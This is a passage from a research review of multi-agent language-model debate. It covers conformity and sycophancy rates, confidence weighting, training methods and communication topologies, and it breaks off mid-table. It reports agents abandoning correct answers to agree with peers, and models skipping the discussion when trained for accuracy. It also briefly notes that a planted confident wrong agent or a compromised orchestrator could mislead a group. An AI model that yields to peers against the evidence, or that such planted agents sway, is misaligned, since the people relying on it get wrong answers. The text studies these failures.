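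The 29.3% figure is also an imprecise measure of conformity. Each agent reconsidered alone only once, and an agent that kept its answer might have changed it on another try, so some of the measured conformity is probably chance. On the other hand, the definition excludes every agent that changed its answer when alone, even if it would also have followed its peers. The rate at which agents changed their answers alone ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus, so no single correction for re-asking will work for all models.

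Many wrong agents also had no correct peer to learn from. Of the 1,811 answers that were still wrong after agents reconsidered them alone, 49.2% came from agents whose four peers were all wrong too, and only 11.3% from agents whose peers were mostly right.

### Relevant messages, irrelevant messages and no messages

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran a similar test with groups of ten copies of a small model. In the debate condition, each agent twice read short versions of its nine peers' solutions and revised its answer. In one control, agents revised twice without any messages, and in another, they read solutions to unrelated problems. All three conditions ended in a vote. The tasks were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger and more unusual ones, and "MMLU-Hard", a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics and formal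 logic.

The correction and subversion rates below come from the debates, and the thresholds are calculated from those rates using the formula. The last three columns give the accuracy of the group's vote. All figures are percentages.

| Task and model | Correction rate | Subversion rate | Threshold | Debate | Unrelated messages | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 6.9 | 73 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
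| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 10.7 | 70.0 | 13 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 10.9 | 42 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.9 | 12.9 | 59 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 17.7 | 14.8 | 54 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8 | 21.4 | 42 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in every row. The differences for Llama are small enough to be chance. The smaller gaps for the other models are also less certain than they appear, because every test except Qwen's on GSM-Hard used only 100 questions, and the margins of error are calculated as if three runs on those questions were 300 different questions.

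When Qwen agents debated GSM-Hard problems, a wrong agent was nearly three times as likely to become right as a right agent was to become wrong, yet debate still did worse than revising alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to the vote settling on wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that agents revising alone also make corrections, perhaps more of them. The rates measured in a debate include changes that agents would have made if they had simply been asked again, so a favourable ratio of corrections to subversions doesn't show that the peers helped.

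Ministral on GSM-Hard is an example of subversion without much conformity. Agents gave up 70% of their right answers but didn't converge on a wrong one. On average, 42.3% of agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 55.2% after revising alone. Unrelated messages lowered accuracy by 17.0 points compared with no messages, and relevant ones lowered it by another 10.6 points. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the extra text in the prompt rather than from the peers' arguments. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a solution to a different problem can still contain a useful method or remind the model of the right format.

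Qwen and Llama, by contrast, did converge. On MMLU-Hard, average agreement among Qwen agents was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after revising alone, although debate made them less accurate. Batra and colleagues also found that, in groups of three, debating agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer more often than agents that reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model.

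### Groups of mixed ability

If agents could recognise good reasoning, a strong agent should improve the answers of weaker ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. Working alone, these models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. Ten different groups of three agents debated for two rounds on each of three benchmarks. The table compares a vote on the initial answers with a vote after the debate for five of the groups.

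| Group | CommonsenseQA (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

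Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. The losses were small when two GPT-4o-mini agents outnumbered a weaker one, and larger when weak agents were in the majority. The group with one of each model improved on two benchmarks, possibly because its agents often start with three different answers and debate breaks the tie. Three Mistral agents fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing. Some of that loss may come from responses without a usable answer rather than from bad arguments.

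Wynn and colleagues also found more subversions than corrections among the agents that changed their answers, and concluded that models favour agreement over challenging flawed reasoning. The counts alone don't establish this, because subversions can outnumber corrections even when a wrong agent is more likely to change its answer than a right one. This happens in the accurate group in the worked example with a threshold of 75%. The experiment also had no control in which agents reconsidered their answers alone.

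Cases in which an agent gave up a correct answer are better evidence of social influence. The more peers agreed with the agent, the less likely it was to give up its answer. This pattern also contradicts the formula's assumption of a constant subversion rate. However, it could reflect either conformity or persuasion, because an agent with fewer peers who agree also reads more arguments against its answer.

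### Measuring sycophancy

Yao and colleagues tried to measure sycophancy directly in debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. One measure, the disagreement collapse rate, considers only questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. It is the share of those questions on which the agents did not end up unanimously agreeing on the right answer or, when a judge decides, on which the judge chose wrongly. A second measure is how often an individual agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement. For a third, GPT-5-mini reads each response and rates, from 0 to 100, how far the agent echoes the others instead of reasoning for itself.

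In debates between two Llama agents on CommonsenseQA, 86.4% of the disagreements collapsed. The figure was 49.4% with three Llama agents and 41.2% with two Llama debaters and a Qwen judge. The measure captures more than sycophancy. A disagreement also counts as collapsed if two agents both keep their original answers, or if three agents finish two to one in favour of the right answer, even though a majority vote would then be correct. A judge may also choose wrongly because it can't solve the problem rather than because one answer sounds better.

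The paper's accuracy figures are more favorable to debate than its abstract, which states that sycophancy makes debates less accurate than a single agent. Debate did worse than the best single agent in seven of 14 comparisons without a judge, but did better in all 14 with one. On MMLU-Pro, two Qwen agents and one Llama agent reached 73.0% without a judge, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone.

Yao and colleagues also varied how agreeable the agents were, using eight sets of instructions that ranged from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. Without a judge, groups of only peacemakers did worst, and groups that mixed the two types did best. Changing the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

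### What in a message changes an answer

A peer's message contains an answer, an argument and some indication of who wrote it. Hao and colleagues examined the effect of the argument by keeping the peer's wrong answer fixed and changing what came with it. The tested model saw the question, a right answer presented as its own earlier one, and one message from a peer.

| Message supporting the wrong answer | GPT-4o moved to it (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
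|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with plausible reasoning about the actual question. Compared with a bare claim, empty text made GPT-4o more likely to give way but DeepSeek less likely to, as if the lack of substance had counted against the peer. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had already seemed susceptible. In almost half of the cases, the prompt attributed a right answer to GPT-4o that it hadn't originally given. The messages with reasoning were also longer than the others.

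Batra and colleagues examined when agents change their answers. They stopped an agent after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written any reasoning, and recorded which option the model assigned the highest probability. Among the debate responses in which Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer, this early reading already matched the new answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when the agent changed its answer after reconsidering alone. The corresponding figures were 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma 4 E4B, and 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

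In many of these cases, the reasoning an agent wrote after reading its peers explained a decision it had largely made already, so the transcript is a poor guide to why the agent changed its mind. The agent may still have considered its peers' arguments, because a model can process reasoning while reading it. An agent reconsidering alone has no new argument to read, so any new idea has to come from what it writes.

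Agents' answers also depended on who appeared to have written each response. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's own earlier response and a disagreeing peer's response, leaving the text of each unchanged. The swap roughly doubled the odds that Qwen would choose the peer's answer over its original one, and nearly quadrupled them for Gemma. Moving the peer's response elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

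The researchers also varied the description of the peer. Changing its track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that a model gave the peer's answer by about 1.7 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing its status from an ordinary member of the public to a tenured professor had much less effect, from almost none for Llama to about a doubling of the odds for Gemma. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. Preferring reliable sources is sensible, but the models had no way to check whether the description was true.

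### Attempts to make agents hold firm

Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents less willing to give up right answers. They borrowed a method from political surveys, in which people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they can earn money for being right. They told the models that each right answer would earn a fixed payoff and each wrong one nothing, and instructed them to maximise the total. Subversions didn't become noticeably rarer, and in many cases became more frequent.

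This experiment is weak evidence about incentives because the researchers only described the payoff in the prompt and didn't train the models on it. For two of the three benchmarks, they had already asked for the most accurate answer possible in the original prompt, so the new instruction added little. The experiment does show that telling a model to prioritise accuracy doesn't make it better at recognising the right answer.

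Hao and colleagues used features of the initial answers to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, then gave only the most susceptible fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. In that group, switches from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve. When they instead used the answer key to select agents that started with the right answer and were likely to abandon it, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Resisting peers preserves wrong answers as well as right ones, and without the answer key the system can't reliably tell which agents are right.

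### Why agents yield in one setting and hold firm in another

In Qian's opinion debates, by contrast, agents seldom changed their answers. Two or three models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, discussed survey questions on political and social issues. Each agent chose an option and wrote a short statement of its position, then replied to a peer's arguments. Qian assigned each reply a friendly tone (look for common ground), a neutral one, or a hostile one (test the other position and don't agree without a good reason). Agents also labelled how far they agreed with the message they were answering.

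The agents' agreement labels followed the assigned tone. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the labels or the tone instructions mostly gave the same ratings, so the text of the replies had changed too. But between 92.2% and 96.6% of the agents' final choices were the same as their initial ones.

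Many of these agents may have had no reason to switch because they started with the same answer as their peer, in which case keeping it doesn't show resistance. The label describes agreement with a peer's message, not with the peer's answer, and agents that chose the same option could still argue about the reasons. In one debate, both agents completely disagreed with the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls, yet one of them challenged two of the other's arguments.

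In a more informative follow-up, Qian privately instructed one agent to oppose the central conclusion of its peer's message. The share of recipients that reported mild disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but only 7.7% changed their option, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. However, agents that reported strong agreement with a peer's objection switched options every time in the all-OpenAI groups and 55% of the time in the mixed groups.

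Hao and colleagues' result differs from Qian's partly because the two studies count different cases. In Hao's study, agents changed 50.6% of their answers after reading their peers' reasoning, but that figure covers only the questions where the group disagreed, about a fifth of the total. If no agent would have changed its answer on the other questions, about 11% of all answers changed. Qian's figures, which include agents that already agreed, imply changes in 3.4% to 7.8% of cases, which is much closer to 11% than to 50.6%.

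Differences between the questions probably explain some of the rest. On a disputed exam question, an agent's initial answer is often wrong, and a peer's solution may reveal a specific mistake. Answers to opinion questions seldom contain mistakes of this kind. Qian suggests that agents hold firm because they share the same prompt and knowledge, so their peers rarely raise something they have missed. In one of the few debates where an agent switched, its peer had pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question. But shared context can't be the whole explanation, since the GPT-4o agents also had identical prompts and often changed their answers.

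How a debate prompts agents to revise may also affect whether they change their answers. Wynn and colleagues used a prompt that presents the other agents' reasoning as advice and asks for an updated answer, which encourages the agent to change. Qian's agents had to reply to a peer and include their current choice in the reply. Qian's agents also faced one or two peers, while the GPT-4o agents faced four, who could form a large majority against them.

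An agent's own previous answer can also keep it from changing its mind. In Qian's debates, when Qwen3.8-27B had seen only the question, it gave an average probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. Once its stated answer was in the conversation, the average was 93.0%. After a peer objected, the model often said it "mostly" rather than "completely" agreed with its earlier statement, but it remained almost certain of the option it had chosen. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that text influences an agent more when it is labelled as the agent's own.

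Finally, some models are more easily swayed than others. In the test with a fixed wrong answer, GPT-4o adopted the bare answer about three times as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qian's agents were newer models that reasoned before replying, which may have made them less likely to change their answers. Because the experiments differ in questions, prompts, group sizes and models, they can't show how much each factor contributes. Running the three conditions of Hao and colleagues on opinion questions, with the same models and prompts, would at least isolate the effect of a question having a right answer.

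## How a correct minority can prevail

A majority vote fails whenever most of the group agrees on a wrong answer, even if another member is right. Debate can still succeed, because the wrong agents may switch before the final vote. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those.

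### How strong the pull has to be

Debate can also overturn a correct majority. It is more accurate than a majority vote only if correct minorities prevail in more cases than correct majorities are overturned. Since majorities are usually right more often than minorities, agents must be more easily persuaded by right answers than by wrong ones.

Suppose three agents split two to one between a right and a wrong answer. In one debate round, each wrong agent switches with probability 0.4 and each right agent with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If the lone agent is right, the group reaches a right majority when that agent stays and at least one peer joins it, or when it leaves and both peers switch:

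0.8 × (1 − 0.6²) + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.544

If the lone agent is wrong, the same reasoning gives a 23.2% chance that the group ends with a wrong majority. Debate therefore corrects 54% of groups in which the minority is right and misleads 23% of those in which the majority is right. It would match a majority vote if the minority were right in 30% of splits. In the debates of He and colleagues, the minority was right in 25.5% of splits, so another round at these rates would correct about 95 groups and mislead about 119. Debate would do worse than the vote even though right answers attract agents twice as strongly as wrong ones.

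If only 10% of agents with the right answer switched away from it, the break-even share would fall to 17%, and the same round would rescue about 104 groups and lose 60. Choi and colleagues cut this switching rate to zero by using the answer key to lock in right answers. A practical method needs some other sign that an answer is right.

### Confidence as a source of pull

One possible sign is how sure each agent is. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, researchers at Cambridge and Sheffield had agents state a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. They then adapted the counting model of Choi and colleagues so that an answer adds its confidence, scaled to at most one, instead of adding one. If an agent starts with belief p in the right answer and a total count of S, and reads right answers with total confidence R and wrong answers with total confidence W, then

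new belief = (pS + R) / (S + R + W)

They prove that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents tend to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. In the earlier example of five agents with a belief of 0.6 and a total count of 5, suppose right answers always come with confidence 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.4. One round then raises the expected belief from 0.6 to 0.655.

That is still below the 68.3% accuracy of a plain vote on the initial answers, so a rising belief doesn't by itself mean that debate beats a vote. A second vote after the exchange would be right 76.2% of the time. But weighting the initial votes by confidence, with no debate, would be right 91.3% of the time, because two right answers have more total confidence (1.6) than three wrong ones (1.2). When confidence is this informative, a weighted vote can also let a correct minority win, and the published experiments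 don't compare debate with this kind of vote.

The theorem also needs a slightly stronger condition than higher average confidence. Suppose right answers have confidence 1 or 0.01, equally often, and wrong answers always have 0.5. Right answers then have the higher average, but in the five-agent example, expected belief in the right answer falls slightly. The proof fails in this case because it replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages.

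The researchers' other change affects only the starting answers. They sample ten and keep the five with the most distinct answers. This raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. The change doesn't make agents better at recognising the right answer, and it discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of the ten samples are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the right answer's share falls from seven in ten to two in five. The supporting proof assumes that a group with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed as one with fewer.

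The table shows averages over the six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate, varied starting answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate, trained to use confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate, both changes | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Debate, varied answers, trained without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |

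With both changes, debate beats the vote by about two points. Judging by the last two rows, confidence accounts for about two points with Qwen and one with Llama. But the vote came from the untrained models and needed only five responses. The debaters each answered once and then most likely revised four times, for 25 responses in total. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, assuming prompts are as long as responses, that takes as much computation as 65 independent samples, not counting the five extra starting answers. The comparison doesn't show whether a larger vote would have closed the gap.

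### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

An agent's stated confidence can be too high overall, or it can fail to distinguish the agent's right answers from its wrong ones. The second failure matters more to whether a correct minority can prevail. An agent that reports a confidence of 9 when right and 8 when wrong is overconfident but still informative. However, the difference is far too small for two right agents to outweigh three wrong ones, because their confidence would total 18 against 24.

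Before training, the confidence of the models in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. On a set of hard questions, a randomly chosen right answer from Qwen had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 58% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for Llama was 64%, and uninformative confidence would give 50%. Training raised these figures to 75% for Qwen and 76% for Llama. It also reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 22 to 15 percentage points for Qwen and from 26 to 17 for Llama.

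The training rewards an agent with log w when its answer is right and log(1 − w) when it is wrong, where w is its stated confidence from 0 to 1. An agent that is right 70% of the time averages −0.61 if it states 0.7 and −0.76 if it states 0.9, so it earns the highest average reward by stating its actual accuracy. Another stage rewards agents for answering correctly after reading their peers' responses, but during it the models began to skip the discussion and print only an answer. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", which a model can produce without considering anyone's argument.

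In one debate in the appendix, a correct minority prevailed even though the confidence scores favored other answers. The question was which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon, and the answer is third quarter. Only one of five agents said so, with a confidence of 2, while two chose waning crescent (2 and 3) and two chose full moon (3 and 3). One of the full-moon agents then switched to third quarter, calling the lone agent's reasoning "particularly strong", and raised its confidence from 3 to 8, though its new explanation still allowed that the Moon might be full. The switch came from the lone agent's argument, or from luck, rather than from its confidence score. The increase in confidence shows that a score given after debate may partly reflect what an agent has just read. An attacker could exploit this influence by placing a confident wrong agent in the group.

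A model's token probabilities can be used to gauge its confidence instead of what it states. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* examined the least probable token in each final answer on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Answers were right 85.5% of the time when that token's probability was at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was below 0.5. Wang and colleagues had found almost no such signal in the probability of a whole solution, so the token probabilities of the answer may be more informative than those of the working. Since even the least certain answers were right about half the time, a low probability is a reason to check an answer but not enough to reject it.

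### Spotting a right minority from the transcript

He et al. try to correct the final vote without changing the debate. The majority vote after two debate rounds was 74.3% accurate. Recognising every correct minority would raise accuracy to 84.3%.

Their classifier combines many small decision trees to estimate the probability that the lone dissenter is right, using 22 features of the debate. Fourteen come directly from the log, such as how often agents changed position and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. GPT-4o supplies the other eight by rating the arguments without seeing the answer key. The system reverses the vote when the estimated probability passes a threshold.

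| Rule for two-to-one splits | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |
| Perfect recognition | 175 | 0 | +10.0 |

The classifier identified 22% of the correct minorities, and 19% of its reversals were wrong. Its net gain was about a sixth of the ten points. GPT-4o identified more correct minorities but did more harm than good, because reversals improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. He and colleagues attribute this to knowledge gaps that GPT-4o shares with the debaters, but it may instead have reversed too readily, since nobody tuned it to be cautious.

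The gain of 1.7 points is probably too high. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on different questions, but they chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.1 points, and that threshold was also chosen using the scored predictions. Positive results with 20 random seeds show that the classifier's training is stable, but they don't show that the thresholds would work on new questions.

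The largest improvement, eight points, was on GSM8K, where the vote scored a surprisingly low 70.8%. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a single Gemini 2.0 Flash agent scored 88.4% on a variant of those problems. The sample may have been unusually hard, or the assigned roles and the scoring may have lowered accuracy compared with a simpler setup. The baselines include neither the strongest of the three models working alone nor a vote over as many responses as the debate used.

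### Training models to debate

Reinforcement learning can instead teach agents to prefer right answers when they read them. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, that preference comes from the private critique that each agent adds to its counts. If the critique puts more weight on the right answer than the agent's current belief does, by an amount δ, then

expected change in belief = δ / (S + C)

where S is the agent's total count and C is the weight that the critique and the peers' answers add in the round. With S = 5, five peer answers and a critique of weight 1 that puts 0.8 on the right answer, an agent with a belief of 0.6 has δ = 0.2 and C = 6. Its belief rises by 0.2/11, or 1.8 percentage points. The same advantage in the next round adds only 1.2 points, because the agent's count has grown.

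The training is meant to make δ positive. The model writes eight solutions to a maths problem, and a program gives +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. The researchers keep only problems that have both right and wrong solutions. They then take one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, shuffle their order, and prompt the model to examine both and answer again. The program scores these new answers in the same way, and training makes responses that scored above their group's average more likely. Each answer appears once in the prompt, so the model can't succeed by following the majority. When the less common answer is right, the model earns the reward only by choosing it.

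Five copies of the trained model then debated for one round. The control model was trained on the same kind of rewards, but without debates. The scores are averages over MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025).

| Model and training | Vote of five (%) | Debate (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 32.8 | 33.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-debate | 34.1 | 35.8 | +1.7 |
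| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 52.8 | 52.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, self-debate | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-debate | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

The same trained model produced both the vote and the debate, so better problem-solving alone can't explain the last column. But the averages weight a 30-problem AIME set as heavily as the 500 problems of MATH-500, where debate gained 0.2 points with the 8B model and lost 1.1 with the 4B. Weighting every problem equally shrinks the 8B model's gain from 4.9 points to about 1.3.

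A larger vote also did better than debate. With the self-debate 8B model, a vote over 32 answers scored 93.6% on AMC 2023, 43.4% on AIME 2024 and 34.4% on AIME 2025, while debate scored 88.0%, 37.9% and 32.2%. Debate uses at most as much compute as 30 samples, so the vote used slightly more. On MATH-500, a vote over only four answers scored 88.4% and debate 88.2%, so communication brought no gain there. The test settings may have differed, since the vote of five on AMC 2023 was no more accurate than the model's average single answer in the other test.

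*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains separate roles on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Three generators answer, and three critics read those answers and give their own. A critic's training signal is 2(c − g) plus a small bonus for brevity, where c is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if not, and g is the share of generators that were right. Before the bonus, a right critic gets 2 when all the generators were wrong and 0 when all were right, so critics appear to be rewarded most for overturning a wrong consensus.

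Subtracting g has less effect than it seems to, because for any one question g is the same whatever the critic writes. In standard reinforcement learning, subtracting such a constant changes how noisy the training is but not, on average, which responses it favours. Consistent with this, critics trained with the special signal averaged 41.9% over five maths benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for critics trained with the usual one, a difference that could be due to chance.

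The untrained model scored 39.9% in the same debate, so the training added two points in total. Pulici and colleagues averaged the critics' individual scores and did not compare debate with a vote. They acknowledge that they don't yet know whether their method beats using the same computation for one strong model.

### What the methods need and which gains hold up

The remaining method takes less compute because it usually skips the debate. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a leader answers alone and stops if its token probabilities indicate high confidence. Otherwise, it consults one peer at a time, starting with a critic, until its confidence is high enough. The gain in accuracy is at least uρδ, where u is the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, ρ is the share of those on which a peer supplies a right answer, and δ is the increase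 in the leader's chance of being right after reading that answer. With values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the gain is at least six percentage points. The proof assumes that the leader loses no accuracy on average when no peer is right, which is doubtful because agents in other experiments often abandoned right answers.

| Method | Requirements | Gain over a vote (points) | Result at similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
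| *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* | Retraining on checkable answers, informative confidence | About 2 | Not tested |
| He and colleagues | Debates labelled with the right answer | 1.1 to 1.7 | Not tested |
| *Learning from Self-Debate* | Retraining on checkable answers | 1.7 to 4.9 | A larger vote mostly scored higher |
| Pulici and colleagues | Retraining on checkable answers | Not measured | Not tested |
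| *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* | Access to informative token probabilities | 0.8 (Gemini, MATH-500) | 1.6 points ahead |

Only the selective method scored higher than a vote of independent answers when both used nearly the same number of tokens. On MATH-500 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one run of the selective method scored 87.2% with about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote over five such runs scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, while a vote of seven independent answers scored 86.4% with 5,200. The 1.6-point lead is eight questions out of 500, on one benchmark with one model, so it could be due to chance. The experiment does not support debating every question, since ordinary debate used 11,800 tokens and scored 74.8%, below the 80.0% of a single agent.

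## Who hears whom and in what order

In most of the debates so far, every agent read every other agent's latest response. Whoever sets up a debate can also limit who reads whom, make the agents speak in turn, or remove messages before anyone reads them. Each of these choices affects how far an error spreads, and usually how far a correction spreads.

### Topologies and speaking order

In a full topology, every agent reads all the others' responses. In a ring, a common sparse topology, each agent reads only its two neighbours, or only the agent before it if the ring is one-way. In a star, or central topology, one agent (the hub) reads everyone and the others read only the hub. Five agents read a total of 20 responses per round in a full topology, 10 in a two-way ring and eight in a star.

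In simultaneous debate, agents revise their answers using the responses from the previous round, as in the procedure of Du and colleagues. In sequential debate, agents speak in a fixed order and read everything written so far, including earlier responses from the same round. Only the first speaker answers before reading anyone else, so the agents don't produce a set of independent initial answers to vote on.

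### One false claim among five agents

Suppose agents A, B, C, D and E debate simultaneously, and A's initial answer contains a false claim. In a full network, the other four have all read it after one round. In a two-way ring, only A's neighbors, B and E, have read it. C and D can see it in the second round, but only if B or E repeats it. In a star, only the hub reads it at first, unless A is the hub, in which case the other four do. A compromised orchestrator would have the same reach.

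Suppose A sticks to its claim. When each other agent first reads the claim, it has a 50% chance of accepting and repeating it, and otherwise rejects it permanently. The claim wins the vote if at least two of the four accept it.

| Topology | Claim has a majority after one round (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 69 | 69 |
| Two-way ring | 25 | 50 |
| Star, A is the hub | 69 | 69 |
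| Star, another agent is the hub | 0 | 44 |

If A is instead the only agent with the right answer, the same figures are its chances of correcting the group, so the ring blocks A's corrections as much as it blocks A's errors.

The example leaves out the answers that compete with A's. In the full network, B reads one peer in favour of the claim and three against it, while in the ring it reads one on each side. An agent that follows the majority would reject the claim in the full network but could accept or reject it in the ring. Fewer links therefore don't guarantee that fewer agents adopt an error.

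### Tests of sparse debate

Yunxuan Li and colleagues introduced sparse debate in 2024 and tested it on GPT and Mistral models. According to the summary of their work in *PEAR* (2026), which describes a method for changing which agents hear each other during a debate, sparse debate matched or beat full debate with much less computation.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered MMLU questions. The researchers started with a fully connected group and removed links at random until only a chain was left, in which each agent reads the one before it. They made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, and checked whether the group's answer became wrong. They also gave one agent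 the right answer on 500 questions that the group had answered incorrectly, and checked whether the group's answer became right.

They scored each topology by how often these changes reversed the outcome, dividing each reversal by the square root of the agent's number of links. The chain scored up to 19% lower than the full group when the change was an error, and the full group scored 10.5% higher than the chain when it was a correction. Accuracy was highest in groups with connectivity between these two. Because the scoring discounts reversals caused by well-connected agents, the unadjusted difference between dense and sparse groups was probably larger.

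The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes chains as prone to error propagation, which seems to contradict this result. The difference may come from where the error starts. An error by the first agent can pass down the whole chain, while one by the last agent reaches no other agent, and Shen's team averaged over the agents. Their agents also acted one after another within each round, so even in the "full" group each agent read only those before it. The result may not apply to simultaneous debate.

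In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026), the best topology depended on group size. The agents ran Qwen3-8B, and in the ring topology, messages travelled in only one direction.

| Accuracy (%) | Full | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 73.3 | 67.2 | 69.0 |
| Five agents | 51.6 | 58.3 | 57.0 |

Going from three agents to five lowered scores by almost 22 points in the full topology and about nine in the ring. Adding agents seldom does this much harm in other experiments, so these tasks may have been unusually difficult for densely connected groups.

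Other results suggest that topology makes little difference to accuracy. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared full and sparse debate among four agents on six benchmarks. Averaged over four small models, sparse debate scored about one point higher. But they also report two sets of scores for a vote without debate, where topology can't matter, and for one model those scores differ by 2.5 points. Random variation between runs could therefore explain sparse debate's apparent advantage.

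Links may not need to be chosen carefully either. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (2025) compared a full topology, a ring, a ring with a few long-distance shortcuts, and random links redrawn every round. The random links had the highest accuracy and required the least communication on several tasks. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) also favours random peers as an efficient form of sparse debate. In the five-agent example, if C reads two random peers each round, it has a 75% chance of reading A directly within two rounds, without relying on B to repeat the claim. Shen and colleagues found that two methods that learn which links to keep did no better than random graphs of moderate density.

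### The first speaker's advantage

In sequential debate, the order of speaking also matters. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one strong agent in a group with two copies of a weaker model and had it speak either before or after them. Each agent spoke four times, and a majority vote on their final answers decided the outcome. The experiment covered ten pairings of models and 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

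To measure influence, the researchers collected each model's answer when it worked alone. They then selected the questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed and the debate ended on one of their two answers. These made up about 45% of all questions. The strong model's influence is the share of the selected questions on which the debate ended on its answer.

| Condition | Strong agent's influence (%) | Group accuracy (%) |
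|---|---|---|
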